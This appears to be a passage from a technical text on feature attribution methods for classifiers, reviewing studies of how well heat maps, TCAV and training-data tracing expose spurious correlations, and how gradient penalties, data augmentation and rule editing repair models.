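| Spurious background | All birds on a sky, all dogs in a bamboo forest | Most highlighted the background |
| Wrong labels | 10% of training labels flipped | They looked much the same as with correct labels |
| Lost training | Trained weights replaced by random ones, layer by layer | Those of several methods barely changed |
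| Unfamiliar inputs | Pictures of clothes given to networks trained on other images | They often looked normal |

The classifier with the planted backgrounds was right on 97% of pictures that showed only sky or bamboo, so it had learned to use the backgrounds. The researchers measured how visually similar each heat map was to an ideal map that put all the credit on the background, on a scale where unrelated images score near 0 and identical ones score 1. IG scored 0.70 and plain gradients scored 0.62. But SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, the two methods that did best in the remove-and-retrain test, scored only 0.06 and 0.08.

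Those two did much better, at 0.89 and 0.98, against a second ideal map. However, the researchers made that map from each method's own attribution for the background without the animal, so the score partly compared each method with itself. Their conclusion that the methods identify a spurious background is sound for most of them, including IG.

Wrong labels were much harder to find. The researchers compared heat maps of the same training image from two models, one trained with the right label for that image and one with the wrong label. The similarity was between 0.73 and 0.99 for all methods. This is not very surprising, since an attribution divides credit among the parts of an input, which don't include the label.

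Methods that trace predictions back to training examples are better suited to such faults. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, Bacha and George (2025) combine this tracing with feature attribution to link a prediction to specific regions of specific training images. In their experiments, the method identified training examples that caused misclassifications and exposed shortcuts, based on small patches, that conventional attribution had missed.

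The test with pictures of clothes shows the danger of judging heat maps by eye. For the same picture, IG's heat maps from a network trained on clothes and one trained on handwritten digits had a visual similarity of 0.69, but the correlation between their pixel rankings was −0.003. Anyone who looked at the map from the digit network would have seen the outline of a garment and might have assumed that the network was working properly.

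### What people notice

The same researchers asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. The participants saw photographs of dogs, the model's predictions and heat maps, and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend the model for sale. The median ratings for three of the models were:

| Model | Gradient | SmoothGrad | IG |
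|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Spurious background | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Wrong labels in training | 1 | 2 | 1 |

With IG, the median was the same for the sound model and the one that relied on the background. Most participants noticed that the second model's heat maps highlighted the wrong part of the image, but some recommended it anyway. They rejected the models with other faults more firmly, mainly because the predictions were visibly wrong. Heat maps therefore added little when people could see that the predictions were wrong, and weren't enough when the predictions looked right. The researchers caution that this may depend on the task, since many people can judge a dog's breed for themselves.

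A user often doesn't know what kind of spurious signal to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this situation in *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, using X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. They added a small text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one class. To check whether a model had learned the signal, they added it to images that the model had assigned to other classes. They called the model spurious if more than 85% of these predictions switched to the signal's class, and normal if fewer than 10% did.

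For the user study, 200 people rated dog classifiers on the same scale as before. About half had trained a machine learning model. One group knew that there might be spurious signals and the other did not. The table gives the median ratings:

| Explanation | Not warned: normal model | Not warned: spurious model | Warned: normal model | Warned: spurious model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
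| SmoothGrad heat maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept activation (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

TCAV measures how strongly a prediction depends on a concept that the user supplies, such as stripes. In the user study, people rejected the spurious model only if they had a warning and used TCAV. Without a warning, SmoothGrad and TCAV still lowered the model's median rating from 4 to 3. This drop is a useful hint of doubt, so the title's "may be ineffective" is fairer than the paper's stronger statements. The study did not include IG.

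Adebayo and colleagues also use the heat maps themselves to argue that attribution can't expose a signal when the user looks only at images without it. Their figures for the tag are weak support for this, because IG's heat maps from spurious and normal models did look different on ordinary hand X-rays, with a similarity of only 0.35. But a user with only one model has nothing to compare its heat maps with.

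The false alarms are more worrying. On dog photographs with a tag, the similarity between IG's heat maps and a map that highlighted only the tag was 0.79 for models that relied on the tag and 0.77 for models that didn't. On hand X-rays the difference was larger, 0.67 against 0.46. So a highlighted tag is weak evidence that the model uses it, as one would expect from Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem about complete and linear attributions. Once someone suspects the tag, adding it to other images and counting how many predictions change is a much better test, and requires no attribution.

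### Repairing the data

The most direct repair is to remove the coincidence from the training data. Sundar and Colwell added non-binding molecules that had two of the three groups a rule required. A model can't classify these molecules correctly by detecting only one or two of the groups, so training is more likely to make it use all three. The attributions then missed fewer of the required groups, but they still included groups that weren't in the rule, and the researchers could still construct molecules that the models misclassified. To add such training examples for a real protein, researchers would have to test in a laboratory whether the molecules bind.

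Altering existing examples takes less work when the change is known not to affect the right answer. Mudrakarta and colleagues report that another table question-answering system gained 7% in accuracy when it was also trained on altered tables. Citing earlier work, they warn that a model trained on examples of one attack may learn to get around only that attack. Developers who train a system with the prefix "in not many words" should therefore retest it with different prefixes.

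### Penalising unwanted attributions

Sometimes nobody can collect better data, but people can mark the parts of each input that shouldn't matter. Ross and colleagues introduced a way of using such marks in 2017, called "right for the right reasons". It adds a penalty to the quantity that training minimises:

Loss = ℓ(F(x), y) + λ Σᵢ (mᵢ × ∂F/∂xᵢ)² + β Σⱼ θⱼ²

The first term measures the error on the example x with label y. In the second term, mᵢ is 1 for features that should be irrelevant (and 0 for the others), so training pushes the gradients of those features towards zero. The third term keeps the weights θ small. The constants λ and β set the strength of the two penalties.

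Like any method that relies on a single gradient, this one can miss a feature that affects the score. Let x be the brightness of a hospital tag, and let the score be 1 − ReLU(1 − x), the saturated function for which gradient × input was zero. At x = 2, the tag has raised the score from 0 to 1, but the gradient is 0, so the penalty is also 0 and does not push the model to stop using the tag.

Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, therefore penalise the largest gradient near the example instead of the gradient at the example:

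λ × max ‖m ⊙ ∇F(x + m ⊙ ξ)‖, for all ξ with ‖ξ‖ < ε

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying feature by feature, so only the irrelevant features change. In the example with the tag, any ε above 1 reaches the region where the score is still rising, so the penalty is no longer zero. If the largest gradient is small, no change to the irrelevant features within distance ε can affect the output much. Finding the exact maximum is too slow for real networks, so the researchers approximate it by sampling random changes, searching for the worst one, or computing an upper bound.

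They report average accuracy and the accuracy on the group of examples that the model handles worst. A model that relies on a shortcut typically fails on the group where the shortcut gives the wrong answer. The table shows both figures, with the upper-bound version as the robust penalty:

| Data | Ordinary training: average, worst group | Gradient penalty: average, worst group | Robust penalty: average, worst group |
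|---|---|---|---|
| Digits with a planted grey square | 63.9%, 22.4% | 92.2%, 85.4% | 97.0%, 94.7% |
| Skin images with a planted cue | 50.3%, 48.4% | 68.4%, 68.3% | 78.2%, 78.1% |
| Photographs of skin lesions (ISIC) | 82.0%, 51.7% | 72.5%, 63.0% | 85.4%, 71.5% |
| Photographs of plants | 70.8%, 52.5% | 74.5%, 64.8% | 82.7%, 82.3% |

Even the simple penalty repaired most of the damage on the digits, where the shade of the square revealed the label during training. On the real skin lesions, it raised accuracy for the worst group by 11 points but lowered average accuracy by almost 10. Ghitu and colleagues found that the network had become insensitive to the relevant features as well as the irrelevant ones. *Machine Learning from Explanations* (2025) argues that penalising wrong reasons doesn't necessarily teach a model the right ones, and that removing a known spurious correlation from the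 data is simpler and more effective.

The robust penalty avoided that loss, and the researchers report that it still worked when only 20% of the training examples had marks. But results can vary widely between runs. For the simple penalty on plants, the standard deviation of worst-group accuracy was about 21 points. Neither penalty can repair a fault that nobody has noticed, because someone has to decide what to mark.

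These penalties use gradients instead of IG because computing IG at every training step takes many times longer. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Procedural Fairness via Group Counterfactual Explanation*, do use IG in training, but on small tables of data and with only 8 or 16 steps per attribution. They want the explanation of a person's prediction to be similar whichever group the person is compared with. For each person, they compute IG from two baselines, one for each group. Each baseline is the average of the group's members who have the same true label as that person. They scale the two sets of attributions to the same overall size and penalise the difference between them. A separate penalty discourages unequal error rates.

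On four datasets, this reduced the difference between the explanations by about two-thirds or more, for example from 0.190 to 0.066 on German credit records. The F1 score, which combines precision and the share of positive cases found, stayed within 0.01 of ordinary training. But the main result uses the same quantity that training minimised, so some improvement was almost guaranteed. The size of the improvement is also uncertain. On criminal records, the difference was 0.193 with ordinary training and 0.034 with the full method in the main comparison, but 0.030 and 0.023 in a second experiment on the same data.

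Differences of this kind are also hard to interpret. The model F = x₁ + x₂ applies the same formula to everyone. For a person with the values (2, 2), IG gives credits of (2, 2) when the baseline is one group's average, (0, 0), and (1, 2) when it is the other's, (1, 0). The credits still differ after scaling, only because the groups have different averages. The penalty may therefore push a model away from features that differ between groups, which might be desirable but isn't the same as making its reasoning consistent.

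The gap in error rates between the groups is a better test of the repair. On German credit records, it fell from 0.333 to 0.120, but on the other three datasets it stayed the same or fell only slightly. The method also penalised this gap directly, so even the large improvement can't be credited to the attributions alone.

### Correcting a model through its rules

An expert who can't judge a list of weights may be able to judge a rule. Ngan, Mansouri-Benssassi and colleagues (2024), in *From explanation to intervention*, tried this with a network that detects fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays. Their method works as follows:

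1. Take the 512 kernels in the network's last convolutional layer. A kernel is a filter that responds to a certain visual pattern.
2. For each X-ray, call a kernel "true" if its total activation is above its average over the training images, and "false" otherwise.
3. Fit a decision tree that predicts the network's answer from these true and false values.
4. Use a second network to find nine anatomical regions in the X-rays, and name each kernel after the region it most often responds to, if there is one.
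5. Show the tree to a clinician, who can replace kernels and see how the new rules perform.

The first tree used five kernels. One responded to the upper mediastinum, in the middle of the chest, one to the outline of the heart, and two to the right collarbone. The fifth did not match any region. One rule predicted fluid if the mediastinum kernel and the unidentified kernel were both false. An experienced medical professional could find no connection between fluid and the two collarbone kernels or the unidentified one. The researchers removed these three and added two that responded to the areas where blood vessels and airways enter the lungs.

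| | Network | First rules | Edited rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (share of cases with fluid found) | 95.0% | 93.0% | 93.0% |
| Specificity (share of healthy cases cleared) | 97.5% | 96.0% | 96.5% |
| Fidelity to the network | – | 98.2% | 97.0% |

The edit made the rules more medically sensible with almost no loss. However, these figures don't show how well the rules work on new patients. The validation set had 40 images of each class, and no whole number out of 40 gives a sensitivity of 93.0%. The figures do fit the training set, which had 200 images of each class.

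More importantly, the edit changed the rules but not the network's weights. If the hospital keeps using the network, any fault in it remains, and the clinician now has an explanation that hides that fault. The edit repairs the model only if the rules replace the network, and even then the rules rely on the network to compute the kernels.

The experiment also shows that fidelity is weak evidence of which kernels the network uses. When Ngan and colleagues replaced the heart kernel in the edited rules with another kernel for the same region, fidelity was 96.8%. Three sets of rules based on different kernels thus agreed with the network almost equally often, and the set the clinician prefers may not be the one that best describes the network.

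Setting a kernel's output to zero would test its role directly. The paper describes earlier experiments in which accuracy held up even with 60–70% of the kernels switched off at random. Switching off a suspicious kernel may therefore change very little, because other kernels can carry the same information. Testing whether the network still uses the collarbone would also require altering that part of the X-ray and seeing whether the prediction changes.
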